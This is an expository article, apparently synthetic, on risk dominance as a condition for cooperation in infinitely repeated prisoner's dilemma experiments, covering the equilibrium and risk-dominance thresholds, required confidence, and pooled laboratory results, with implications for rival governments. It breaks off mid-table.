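# Risk dominance as the condition for cooperation in repeated-game experiments, and what it implies for rival governments

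## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the problem of many equilibria

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a situation in which two parties would both gain from mutual restraint, but each does better for itself by breaking it. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) include the arms budgets of military rivals and the prices of two firms that share a market. Game theorists expect restraint to fail when the parties meet only once, but it can survive when they expect to keep meeting, because each can later punish the other for breaking it. Since the late 1970s, experimenters have tried to find out whether it does survive by paying people to play the repeated game.

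### The game played once

The prisoner's dilemma gets its name from a story that the mathematician Albert Tucker devised to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both are convicted but get early parole. If neither confesses, each serves a token sentence on a lesser charge. Each suspect is better off confessing whatever the other does, so both confess, and both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent.

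Staying silent counts as cooperating (with the other suspect) and confessing as defecting. The two moves give each player four possible payoffs, which have conventional letters:

| Own move | Other's move | Payoff | Example, in points | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | R, the reward | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | S, the sucker's payoff | 1 | −ℓ |
| Defect | Cooperate | T, the temptation | 4 | 1 + g |
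| Defect | Defect | P, the punishment | 2 | 0 |

The points in the example come from *The Stag Hunt*, an address by the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) to the American Philosophical Association. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers often also require that 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. In the example, defecting earns 4 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 2 instead of 1 against a defector, so it is the better choice whatever a player believes the other will do.

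The last column puts games with different payoffs on one scale. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of the experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) subtract P from every payoff and divide by R − P. Mutual defection is then worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, so two numbers describe the game. The temptation gain, g = (T − R)/(R − P), is the extra payoff from defecting on a cooperator. The exploitation loss, ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P), is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector, compared with mutual defection. Both are 1 in the example. Raising R while holding the other payoffs fixed shrinks both, because both are divided by R − P. In their pooled data, they found no sign that the rescaling leaves out anything that affects behaviour.

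The exploitation loss matters a good deal for rivals. The philosopher Philip Pettit described dilemmas in which a lone defector leaves the cooperators worse off than if nobody had cooperated. His main example is disarmament, where the one party that keeps its weapons can subjugate the rest. Every two-player prisoner's dilemma has this feature, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, because S is lower than P.

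### Repetition

In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, persuaded two colleagues to play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in succession. If both players know that round 100 is the last, rational players defect in it because neither can be punished afterwards. They can foresee this in round 99, so they know that nothing they do then will affect round 100, and they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Real players seldom follow it back to the first round, but it shows that the threat of punishment works between rational players only if there is no known last round. John Nash, in comments on a draft of Flood's report, had already distinguished a game with a fixed number of rounds from one with no definite end.

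Researchers usually model an open future with a continuation probability, δ. After each round (one play of the prisoner's dilemma), the game continues with probability δ and otherwise stops. The whole sequence of rounds with one partner is a supergame. A supergame lasts 2.5 rounds on average when δ = 0.6 and ten when δ = 0.9, but in both cases the players never know that a round will be the last. Mathematically, δ works just like a discount factor, the number by which a player multiplies the value of a payoff that arrives one round later.

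A strategy for a supergame is a complete plan, with a move for every history that could arise. Three simple ones recur in the literature:

- Always Defect defects in every round, whatever happens.
- Grim cooperates until anyone defects and then defects for ever.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's previous move.

Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best reply to the other, so that neither player gains by switching alone. This is a weak test for a long game because it allows threats that no player would actually carry out. Reinhard Selten's stricter notion of 1975, subgame-perfect equilibrium, requires the strategies to remain best replies to each other after every possible history, including histories that the strategies would never produce.

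Two players who both follow Grim can pass this test. At δ = 0.6, with the points above, a player who follows Grim against Grim expects 3 points a round for 2.5 rounds, or 7.5. A player who defects at once gets 4 points in the first round and then 2 a round for an expected 1.5 more rounds, or 7 in total, so cooperating is the better reply. The threat is also credible, because after a defection each player expects the other to defect forever, and the best reply to that is to defect. No strategy punishes defection more harshly than Grim, so if Grim cannot sustain mutual cooperation in a supergame, no strategy can. With these payoffs, Grim fails to sustain it when δ is below one half.

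Tit-for-tat fails the test. If Ann and Bob both play it and Ann defects once, Bob then defects while Ann returns to cooperating, then Ann defects while Bob cooperates, and so on. At δ = 0.6, Bob expects about 7.2 points from retaliating and 7.5 from overlooking her defection, after which both would cooperate again. So he would rather forgive, and Ann can work that out in advance.

### More equilibria than predictions

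Always Defect is also an equilibrium at every value of δ, because cooperating with a partner who always defects loses points and gains nothing in return. The same supergame can therefore have both lasting cooperation and permanent defection as subgame-perfect equilibria, with many others in between. More generally, the folk theorem shows that if the players are patient enough (δ is close enough to 1), an equilibrium exists for any payoffs that some pattern of play could produce and that give each player more than that player could guarantee alone. Players might cooperate always, never, or in two rounds out of three.

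Theorists have not been happy with this. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, who proved a well-known version of the theorem, called the theory of repeated games "somewhat disappointing" because it makes no sharp predictions. Jean Tirole, in his 1988 textbook on industrial organisation, called the multiplicity "an embarrassment of riches". He was writing about tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement. To get predictions, he suggested, one natural method is to assume that firms coordinate on a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, meaning that no other equilibrium would make one firm better off without making another worse off. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe this as common practice in applied work, and elsewhere they list one of Dal Bó's earlier papers among those that follow it.

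The assumption that players will settle on the cooperative equilibrium has some basis, since both prefer it and both know that. But a player can prefer an outcome without being confident that the other will act on the same preference, and the assumption includes that confidence without giving a reason for it. An argument that two rival governments will hold back because each could retaliate, and because both are better off that way, makes the same assumption if it gives no further reason.

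### The stag hunt inside the repeated game

Strategic uncertainty is doubt about which strategy the other player will follow, even when everyone knows the payoffs and the rules. The stag hunt is a simpler game that isolates this doubt. In Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, hunters can bring down a deer only if they all keep to their posts, but any one can catch a hare alone. In Skyrms's two-person version, a player gets 3 for hunting hare, whatever the other does, 4 if both hunt stag, and 0 for hunting stag alone. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. Unlike in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do.

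A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and so hunts hare. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the hunter thinks the probability that the other will hunt stag too is more than three in four. In a 1988 book, John Harsanyi and Selten made the even-odds case into a criterion for choosing between equilibria. In a symmetric game with two strategies and two such equilibria, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its strategy is a best reply to a partner who plays each strategy with probability one half. Here hare hunting is risk-dominant, although both hunters would prefer to share a stag. If a hare were worth only 1, a hunter facing even odds would expect 2 from the stag and 1 from the hare, so stag hunting would be both the better equilibrium and the risk-dominant one.

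One half is a benchmark for a player with no information either way, and it need not be the true probability. Under maximin, a more fearful rule, a player picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule would reject the stag in every stag hunt, however large the stag, because hunting it alone has the worst outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that maximin suits zero-sum games, where the opponent wants the player to do badly, whereas a fellow hunter has no such wish. The even-odds test is also worth taking seriously because it had predicted behaviour well in one-shot games, as Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) note in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. It can fail even there, and Skyrms cites an experiment in which people hunted stag when it was risky to do so.

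The repeated prisoner's dilemma turns out to contain a stag hunt. Take the points from the first table and δ = 0.6, and let each player choose, once and for all, between Grim and Always Defect. Skyrms, who calls Grim "Trigger", works out the expected total for the whole supergame:

| Own strategy | Other plays Grim | Other plays Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | 7.5 | 4 |
| Always Defect | 7 | 5 |

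Grim is the best reply to Grim, and Always Defect is the best reply to Always Defect, so each player wants to cooperate only if sufficiently sure that the other will. In Skyrms's reading, repetition changes the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where cooperation is still a problem because it depends on trust. If the other player is equally likely to choose either strategy, Grim has an expected payoff of 5.75 and Always Defect has one of 6. Cooperation is thus not risk dominant in this supergame, even though it is an equilibrium, but a high enough δ would make it risk dominant.

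Players can choose from endless strategies, so reducing the choice to two needs justification. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) treats Grim and Always Defect as the focal pair, with Grim as the best case for cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette add that risk dominance is hard to apply to the full set of strategies, partly because many of them produce identical play and so cannot be ranked. No cooperative strategy is less risky than Grim against Always Defect, because Grim loses only one round before it stops cooperating. Tit-for-tat does the same against Always Defect, and using it instead of Grim would not change the games in which cooperation is risk-dominant.

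Risk dominance depends on S, a payoff that the equilibrium test ignores. That test assumes a partner who plays Grim, and a cooperator with such a partner never receives S. If S in the example falls from 1 to −10, the comparison is still 7.5 against 7. But the upper right-hand entry drops from 4 to −7, and few people would then cooperate with a stranger. In *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, Spagnolo and Blonski criticized standard models of collusion because the payoff from "being cheated upon" plays no role in them. An early version of the argument, Spagnolo and Blonski (2001), concluded that for many payoffs and discount factors non-cooperation risk-dominates every cooperative equilibrium.

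### "Infinite" games in a laboratory

An experiment cannot run for ever, but it can end at random, a method Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced in 1978. After every round, a random draw decides whether the supergame continues, and all the participants know the probability. The experimenter pays them for the points from all rounds. For a player who cares about expected earnings, a round that will take place with probability δ counts as much as a certain round discounted by δ, so the incentives match those of the infinite game.

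Dal Bó and Fréchette ran a modern example of such an experiment with 266 New York University undergraduates in 2005 and 2006. Participants played anonymously at computers. T was 50 points, P was 25 and S was 12, while R was 32, 40 or 48 and δ was one half or three quarters, giving six treatments. On the normalised scale, raising R from 32 to 48 cuts g from 2.57 to 0.09 and ℓ from 1.86 to 0.57. A point was worth $0.006, and participants earned about $26 on average. After each supergame the computer randomly paired participants again, with the same payoffs and δ, and a session ran to between 23 and 77 supergames. Roth and Murnighan's subjects had played only one supergame per treatment, against a pre-programmed opponent, so they had little chance to learn.

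Selten and colleagues doubted that people treat such a game as open-ended, because participants know the session must stop some time, and a known latest round would let backward induction start from there. Dal Bó and Fréchette answer that this requires participants to believe that, at some round, the chance of another is exactly zero. They add that cooperation collapses in the last round of games with a fixed length but shows no similar fall in randomly terminated ones. Participants also seem to grasp the odds reasonably well. When Dal Bó asked how many rounds they expected, the average guesses were 1.96 and 3.81, where the correct answers were 2 and 4. Another worry is that players might meet again in a later supergame, but first-round behaviour did not differ when the matching ruled this out. Dislike of risk might also distort choices. If attitudes to risk mattered much, behaviour should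 have depended on whether experimenters paid for every round or only the last, but this made little difference.

Participants may believe that δ differs somewhat from the announced value, because servers crash and sessions overrun. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore put more trust in comparisons between treatments than in any analysis that depends on the exact value of δ. Even so, experimenters can set the payoffs and the horizon, which outsiders can rarely observe between firms, let alone governments. They can therefore test what must be true of the payoffs and the horizon before people actually cooperate, a question the folk theorem leaves open.

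## Calculating whether cooperation is risk-dominant

The calculation uses only the temptation gain g, the exploitation loss ℓ and the continuation probability δ. In one New York University game, T is 50 points, R is 40, P is 25 and S is 12. Mutual cooperation earns each player 15 points more than mutual defection, and g and ℓ are calculated by dividing the gain and the loss by that difference. Defecting on a cooperator gains 10 points, so g is 10/15, or 0.67. Cooperating with a defector loses 13 points, so ℓ is 13/15, or 0.87.

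### The two thresholds

If each player chooses between Grim and Always Defect, a player's expected total for the supergame is one of four amounts:

| Own strategy | Partner plays Grim | Partner plays Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | 1/(1−δ) | −ℓ |
| Always Defect | 1 + g | 0 |

Two players who both follow Grim each earn 1 per round over an expected 1/(1−δ) rounds, so each has an expected total of 1/(1−δ). The other three totals come entirely from the first round, because both players defect and earn 0 from the second round on.

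Cooperation is an equilibrium if Grim does at least as well as Always Defect against a partner who plays Grim:

1/(1−δ) ≥ 1 + g, which simplifies to g ≤ δ/(1−δ).

The right-hand side is the expected number of rounds after the current one. It is 1 when δ is 0.5, 3 when δ is 0.75 and 9 when δ is 0.9. Each of those rounds is worth 1 if cooperation lasts, so the gain from a single betrayal must not exceed the value of the future cooperation it ends. Solving for δ gives the equilibrium threshold, δ ≥ g/(1+g).

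For risk dominance, the partner is equally likely to play either strategy. Grim then earns ½ × 1/(1−δ) − ½ℓ on average, and Always Defect earns ½(1+g). Grim does at least as well if

g + ℓ ≤ δ/(1−δ).

This gives the risk-dominance threshold, δ ≥ (g+ℓ)/(1+g+ℓ). It is always higher than the equilibrium threshold because it also includes ℓ, which is positive. Two treatments in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey show how much this can matter. Both have δ = 0.75 and g = 1, but ℓ is 1 in the first and 8 in the second. The equilibrium threshold is 0.5 in both. The risk-dominance threshold is 0.67 in the first and 0.9 in the second, so cooperation is risk-dominant only in the first.

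### Required confidence

Even odds are only one possible belief. Let p be the probability that the partner plays Grim. Cooperating then pays if

p × [δ/(1−δ) − g] ≥ (1−p) × ℓ.

The left-hand side is what a player gains by cooperating with a cooperator, times the chance of meeting one. The right-hand side is the loss from cooperating with a defector, times the chance of that. Solving for p gives the required confidence:

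p ≥ ℓ / [ℓ + δ/(1−δ) − g] = (1−δ)ℓ / [1 − (1−δ)(1+g−ℓ)].

Dal Bó and Fréchette use the second form, which they call the size of the basin of attraction of Always Defect because Always Defect is the best reply to every belief below it. It equals 1 at the equilibrium threshold and one half at the risk-dominance threshold, and it falls towards zero as δ approaches 1. If δ is below the equilibrium threshold, no belief makes cooperation worthwhile, and they set the measure to 1 by convention.

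The same inequality can be written as g + [(1−p)/p] × ℓ ≤ δ/(1−δ), which shows the role of the belief more clearly. The exploitation loss is multiplied by the odds that the partner will defect. If the partner is certain to cooperate, the loss drops out, leaving the equilibrium condition. The multiplier is one at even odds and three if the partner has a 25% chance of cooperating. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, derives a threshold for δ for any p, with the two standard thresholds as the cases p = 1 and p = 0.5. With the payoffs above, the threshold is 0.40 for a player who is certain the partner will cooperate, 0.43 at 90% confidence, 0.61 at even odds and 0.77 at 25%.

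### Six laboratory games

For the six treatments of their New York University experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette report these thresholds and levels of required confidence:

| R | g | ℓ | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Required confidence, δ = 0.5 | Required confidence, δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 0.72 | 0.82 | none is enough | 81% |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 72% | 27% |
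| 48 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 38% | 16% |

The last column can be checked by adding up points. At δ = 0.75, a player expects three more rounds after the first. When R is 32, mutual cooperation earns the player 7 points more than mutual defection in each of those rounds, or 21 in all, but the player gives up 18 points in the first round by not defecting. Cooperating with a cooperator therefore earns only 3 points more than defecting, while cooperating with a defector loses 13. On average, cooperating earns at least as much as defecting only if the player puts the chance that the partner will cooperate at 13/16, or 81%, or higher.

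When R is 40, the three later rounds add 45 points and the player gives up 10, for a net gain of 35. The possible loss is still 13 points, so the required confidence is 13/48, or 27%. Cooperation is an equilibrium in both games, so checking only for equilibrium would not distinguish them. In the experiment, participants cooperated in 26% of first rounds in the first game and 61% in the second.

### Where the condition comes from

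Harsanyi and Selten's even-odds test applies to games with two strategies and two equilibria. For larger games they used a more elaborate method, which starts from a player's initial beliefs about which of two equilibria the other will choose and adjusts them gradually until they settle on one. Spagnolo and Blonski explain that this method does not carry over to the infinitely repeated game because it requires a single continuous path from the initial beliefs to an equilibrium. Finite games generally have such a path because their equilibria are isolated from one another, which is not true of infinite games. Harsanyi and Selten also gave priority to an equilibrium that both players prefer whenever it conflicted with the risk-dominant one. Both players always prefer cooperation when it is an equilibrium, so under this rule S could never affect the choice. Harsanyi reversed the priority in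 1995.

Spagnolo and Blonski therefore compare a cooperative equilibrium with permanent defection, which they regard as the one safe equilibrium. They ask what a player would lose by being the only one to deviate from each. A player loses δ/(1−δ) − g by leaving mutual cooperation for Always Defect, and ℓ by leaving mutual defection for Grim. For each equilibrium, they multiply the two players' losses, and the equilibrium with the larger product (the Nash product) is risk-dominant. With identical players both products are squares, so cooperation is risk-dominant if δ/(1−δ) − g is larger than ℓ, which is the condition derived above.

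Harsanyi and Selten also justify the condition without assuming that a player believes the odds are even. In their method, a player does not know how confident the other is that the player will cooperate, and treats every level of confidence from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The other cooperates only if that confidence is above the required level. In the game with R = 40 and δ = 0.75, the chance that the other cooperates is 73%, well above the 27% needed to justify cooperating. With R = 32, the chance is only 19%, and the player would need 81%. The chance equals the required confidence when both are one half, so this method gives the same threshold.

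Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reached the threshold by another route. They set out axioms that a criterion for choosing between cooperation and defection ought to satisfy and showed that only one criterion satisfies them all. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, summarises the axioms, which amount to the following assumptions:

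- Changing the unit or the zero point of the payoffs makes no difference.
- A higher δ can only favour cooperation.
- Cooperation disappears if S falls far enough.
- Whether players cooperate depends on a sum of separate terms for R − P, T − R and P − S.
- T − R, the temptation, and P − S, the loss from being exploited, have the same weight.

The first two are hard to dispute. The third rules out the equilibrium threshold, which stays the same however low S falls. The fourth is more a matter of convenience. For instance, it assumes that players don't worry more about being exploited when the temptation to exploit them is greater, though a cautious player might well.

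The fifth assumption is the most open to question because it restates the 50-50 belief. If p is the probability that the partner cooperates, the exploitation loss has a weight of (1−p)/p relative to the temptation gain, which equals 1 only when p is one half. A player who thinks the partner has a three-in-four chance of cooperating should give the loss a third of the weight of the gain. The axioms therefore offer no independent support for assuming even odds.

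Breitmoser objects that the axioms concern the payoffs of a single round and so have no clear connection to the strategies people might play. He proposes basing the threshold instead on what he calls Semi-Grim strategies. A player who follows one usually cooperates after mutual cooperation and seldom after mutual defection. If only one player cooperated, both cooperate in the next round with the same intermediate probability. Breitmoser proves that an equilibrium of this kind, robust both to small disturbances in the payoffs and to lapses in the players' memory of the last round, exists exactly when δ reaches the risk-dominance threshold. The result does not require players to hold 50-50 beliefs. S matters because players who randomise will sometimes cooperate alone even in equilibrium.

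It is less clear that people play this way. Breitmoser finds Semi-Grim behaviour in data from four experiments, and in a later paper he argues that mixed strategies best describe most participants. Dal Bó and Fréchette disagree. In their pooled data, at least one of five simple, non-random strategies fits every move in 84% of cases, counting only supergames after the fourth that lasted more than one round. This test is fairly lenient because the average supergame lasted about three rounds, and a short sequence of moves can fit several strategies. But the figure is still 79% when they count only supergames of more than two rounds.

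### Distance from the threshold or required confidence

Risk dominance is a yes-or-no test, but an analyst will often want to know by how much a game passes or fails it. Blonski and colleagues measure this by the distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold. An analyst can use it to see how far the horizon could shorten before cooperation stopped being risk-dominant. The distance also distinguishes games in which cooperation is nearly an equilibrium from games in which it is far from one. Required confidence can't distinguish them because it is 1 in all of them.

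Distance from the threshold can mislead because equal increases in δ do not lengthen the expected game equally. Going from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about a fifth of an expected round, while going from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. Distance and required confidence can therefore rank games differently. The game with R = 40 and δ = 0.5 falls short of its risk-dominance threshold by 0.11, and the game with R = 32 and δ = 0.75 by only 0.07, so by distance the second is more favourable to cooperation. But the second requires 81% confidence and the first only 72%. Dal Bó and Fréchette observed slightly more cooperation in the second game (26% of first rounds against 19%), which favours distance, but one pair of games with so little cooperation is weak evidence.

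The pooled data cannot show which measure is better either. Experimenters happened to choose payoffs for which the two nearly always agree, so their correlation across the treatments is −0.92. In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette prefer required confidence for its better theoretical properties. It is also more practical outside the laboratory, because an analyst can compare it directly with an estimate of how likely the rival is to cooperate, which is not possible with a distance of 0.07.

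A third candidate, the distance from the equilibrium threshold, is clearly worse. It leaves out ℓ, and it ranks the game with R = 48 and δ = 0.5 above the one with R = 40 and δ = 0.75, even though the first requires 38% confidence and the second requires only 27%.

### Grim or a more forgiving strategy

The analyst must also decide which cooperative strategy to compare with Always Defect. Real players are often more forgiving than Grim, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies they use most. Replacing Grim with tit-for-tat does not change the comparison with Always Defect.

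A forgiving partner does, however, create an option that the two-strategy table leaves out. A player can defect in the first round to see what the partner does, and then cooperate if the partner turns out to be a cooperator. Against Grim this is useless, because the first defection ends cooperation for good. Against tit-for-tat it costs one round of retaliation. Take R = 40 and δ = 0.75 again. The expected totals in points are:

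| Own plan | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner plays Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate from the start | 160 | 87 |
| Defect once, then cooperate with a cooperator | 149 | 100 |
| Always Defect | 125 | 100 |

As before, cooperating from the start beats Always Defect if a player is more than 27% confident that the other will cooperate. It beats the cautious plan in the middle row only if that confidence is above 54%. At even odds, the cautious plan is the best of the three, even though cooperation is risk-dominant by the usual definition. If both players reason this way, both defect in the first round and neither learns that the other was willing to cooperate.

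Grim is therefore the better choice for a first calculation, because if cooperation is too risky even with Grim, it will also be too risky with a more forgiving strategy. Spagnolo and Blonski predict that the less risky cooperation is, the more forgiving the parties can be when they punish. The choice of strategy can also determine whether risk dominance appears to explain cooperation. For an experiment in which chance sometimes changed the players' moves, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022), in *It's Payback Time*, found that the criterion explained cooperation when they replaced tit-for-tat with a related strategy that can be an equilibrium.

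### Where the calculation can mislead

In some games, few participants play either of the two strategies used in the calculation. In the game with R = 40 and δ = 0.75, for example, an estimated 11% of participants played Always Defect and 4% played Grim, according to Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey. The calculation is better understood as a measure of how risky it is to try cooperating than as a description of what players do. This measure is harder to apply when the payoffs change during the game because, as *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* points out, it is then unclear which two strategies to compare.

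The formulas above also assume that the players are identical. Spagnolo and Blonski extend their theory to players who differ, but the Nash product can then favor cooperation even when one player needs high confidence in the other to cooperate. Suppose that each of two players gains 35 points by cooperating with a cooperator, but one would lose 5 points by cooperating with a defector and the other would lose 100. The product is 1,225 for cooperation and 500 for defection, so cooperation is risk-dominant, yet the second player needs 74% confidence (100/135) and would defect at even odds. The first player needs only 13%, but may not have even that after working out how much the other could lose. With unequal rivals, it is safer to calculate each one's required confidence separately and look at the higher of the two.

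The formulas assume that players care only about their average earnings, but attitudes to risk also matter. In the game with R = 40 and δ = 0.75, a player who cooperates expects either 160 or 87 points, depending on what the other player does, and one who defects expects either 125 or 100. Someone who dislikes risk will need to be more than 27% confident that the other player will cooperate before accepting the wider spread. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that their results hold up under the degree of risk aversion that experimenters typically observe. But their participants had little money at stake, and the formulas do not account for a loss that a player could not survive.

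Participants in these experiments know the payoffs, but people elsewhere seldom do, and an error in a single payoff can change whether cooperation is risk-dominant. If S in the same game were −40 instead of 12, the required confidence would rise from 27% to 65%, while the equilibrium threshold would not move. Games close to the equilibrium threshold are especially sensitive. With R = 32 and δ = 0.75, one extra point for mutual cooperation lowers the required confidence from 81% to 65%. If R were still 32 but the players believed that δ was 0.72, each would need to be certain that the other would cooperate. Even in the laboratory, players may care about more than points. A participant who feels bad about betraying a cooperator gains less from doing so than the payoff table implies.

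Assuming a one-half chance that the other player will cooperate is arbitrary for anyone who knows something about that player. In the game with R = 40 and δ = 0.75, a player who has good reason to think that only one partner in five cooperates should defect, even though cooperation is risk-dominant. With R = 32 and the same δ, a player who is 90% sure that the partner will cooperate should also cooperate, even though cooperation is not risk-dominant. An analyst should therefore compare any evidence about the other side with the confidence that cooperation requires, and assume even odds only when there is no evidence.

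## What the experiments found

In laboratory experiments, people often defect in games where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Few cooperate unless cooperation is also risk-dominant, so risk dominance is close to a necessary condition for high rates of cooperation. It is not sufficient, because in many games where cooperation is risk-dominant, fewer than half of the players cooperate. Rates are high only in games where cooperation is risk-dominant by a wide margin.

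### The New York University experiment

The last two columns of the table show how often participants in Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment cooperated in the first round of a supergame.

| R | δ | Cooperation is | Required confidence | First supergame | All supergames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | not an equilibrium | none is enough | 34% | 10% |
| 40 | 0.5 | an equilibrium only | 72% | 54% | 19% |
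| 32 | 0.75 | an equilibrium only | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 48 | 0.5 | risk-dominant | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 40 | 0.75 | risk-dominant | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.75 | risk-dominant | 16% | 57% | 85% |

In the first supergame, cooperation had little to do with the thresholds. With R = 40, more participants cooperated when δ was 0.5 than when it was 0.75, even though the longer horizon makes cooperation more attractive. The ordering in the last column emerged only as participants gained experience. In supergames that began between the 111th and 120th rounds of a session, 5.5% cooperated where cooperation was not an equilibrium, about as many as in prisoner's dilemmas played only once. The rate was 22% where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, and 71% where it was risk-dominant. In the first ten rounds of the sessions, the three rates were 29%, 31% and 47%.

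Cooperation rates varied widely among the three risk-dominant treatments behind the 71% average. With R = 48 and δ = 0.5, participants cooperated in only 39% of first rounds, even though cooperation passed both tests. Risk dominance has predicted behavior better in one-shot games. Results also differed between sessions with identical rules. Of the nine sessions in which cooperation was risk-dominant, six ended with more cooperation than they began with and three with less. The treatment with R = 48 and δ = 0.75 was the only one in which all three sessions reached high cooperation rates.

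Dal Bó and Fréchette then looked for what best predicted a participant's first move in the last supergame of a session. Required confidence was a strong predictor. After controlling for it, they found no statistically significant effect of whether cooperation was an equilibrium or whether it was risk-dominant. Six treatments are too few to establish this firmly, but the result suggests that willingness to cooperate falls gradually as the risk grows, rather than dropping sharply at a threshold.

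Raising R lowers both g and ℓ, so the experiment cannot show whether the exploitation loss matters in its own right. Testing that requires games in which ℓ changes while g and δ stay the same.

### Changing the exploitation loss alone

Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo ran such games in the other experiment published in 2011. They chose nine combinations of δ, g and ℓ, three of which made cooperation an equilibrium but left it short of risk dominance. Two hundred people took part, in ten sessions of 20, and played 8 or 11 supergames each. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in their survey, give the share who cooperated in the first round of the seventh supergame:

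| δ | g | ℓ | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Required confidence | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | none is enough | 25% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 80% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 67% | 32% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 58% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 36% | 50% |
| 0.875 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 35% | 30% |
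| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 33% | 40% |
| 0.875 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 29% | 35% |
| 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 19% | 40% |

The figures of 32% (δ = 0.75, g = ℓ = 2) and 40% (δ = 0.75, g = ℓ = 1) also include participants from an earlier experiment by Anna Dreber and colleagues, who used the same parameters.

The two treatments with δ = 0.75 and g = 1 provide the most telling comparison. When ℓ was 1, 40% of participants cooperated. When ℓ was 8, none of the 20 did. An analyst who checked only whether cooperation could be an equilibrium would have expected the same behaviour in both. The survey includes two experiments by other researchers with the same δ and g but smaller values of ℓ. Across the four games, cooperation falls as the loss grows: 59% when ℓ is 0.25, 54% when it is 0.5, 40% when it is 1 and zero when it is 8. The required confidence rises from 11% to 80% over the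 same range.

Results from the game with g = 0.5 and ℓ = 3.5 support the same conclusion. Its equilibrium threshold is only 0.33, so a δ of 0.75 exceeds the threshold by more than in any other game played at that δ. Yet only one participant in 20 cooperated. With δ = 0.875, which is high enough to make cooperation risk-dominant, six in 20 did.

Other comparisons fit the pattern less well. When g and ℓ are both 2, the same increase in δ also takes the game across the risk-dominance threshold, but cooperation was only 3 percentage points higher. A quarter of the participants cooperated in the one treatment where cooperation was not an equilibrium, more than in two of the treatments where it was. No more than half cooperated in any of the five treatments where cooperation was risk-dominant. Most of these figures come from one session of 20 people, so differences of 10 or 15 points may be due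 to chance. The drop from 40% to zero is much harder to attribute to chance, although participants in a session influence one another, so 20 who all defect provide less evidence than 20 independent observations would.

### Fifteen papers together

Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey pools the raw data from both experiments with those from other laboratories. They used economics papers in which the same two people played a fixed prisoner's dilemma for a whole supergame and saw each other's moves. They included every such paper they knew of that had appeared before 2014 or was their own, if they had access to the data. When the payoffs or δ changed partway through a session, they used only the data from before the change. This gave them 15 papers, 32 treatments, 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices.

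They split the treatments first by whether cooperation was an equilibrium and then by whether it was risk-dominant. The figures are again for cooperation in the first round:

| Supergame | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium | Not risk-dominant | Risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.3% | 51.2% | 35.6% | 54.2% |
| 7 | 13.9% | 48.8% | 16.1% | 55.9% |
| 15 | 16.7% | 53.1% | 20.3% | 63.1% |

In supergame 15, the gap is 36 points for the first split and 43 for the second. The larger gap does not establish that risk dominance is the better predictor, because the two splits sort nearly all the treatments in the same way. Cooperation is neither an equilibrium nor risk-dominant in eight treatments, six of them one-shot games, and it is both in 19. Only the other five treatments, where cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, can show whether people cooperate under those conditions.

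The last row of the table also lacks some of the best evidence, because only 1,030 of the participants played a fifteenth supergame. Blonski and colleagues' sessions had ended by then, so the row omits two of the five treatments between the thresholds, including the one with ℓ = 8.

In the seventh supergame, when the five treatments where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant were all still running, the shares of participants who cooperated were 0%, 5%, 20%, 26% and 32%. The average, weighted by the number of participants, was about 21%, compared with 14% where cooperation was not an equilibrium and 56% where it was risk-dominant. Cooperation was therefore slightly more common where it was only an equilibrium than where it was not, and much more common where it was also risk-dominant.

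The risk-dominant treatments still differ a great deal from one another. They separate fairly cleanly by how far δ exceeds the risk-dominance threshold:

| Cooperation is | Treatments | Range of cooperation, supergame 7 |
|---|---|---|
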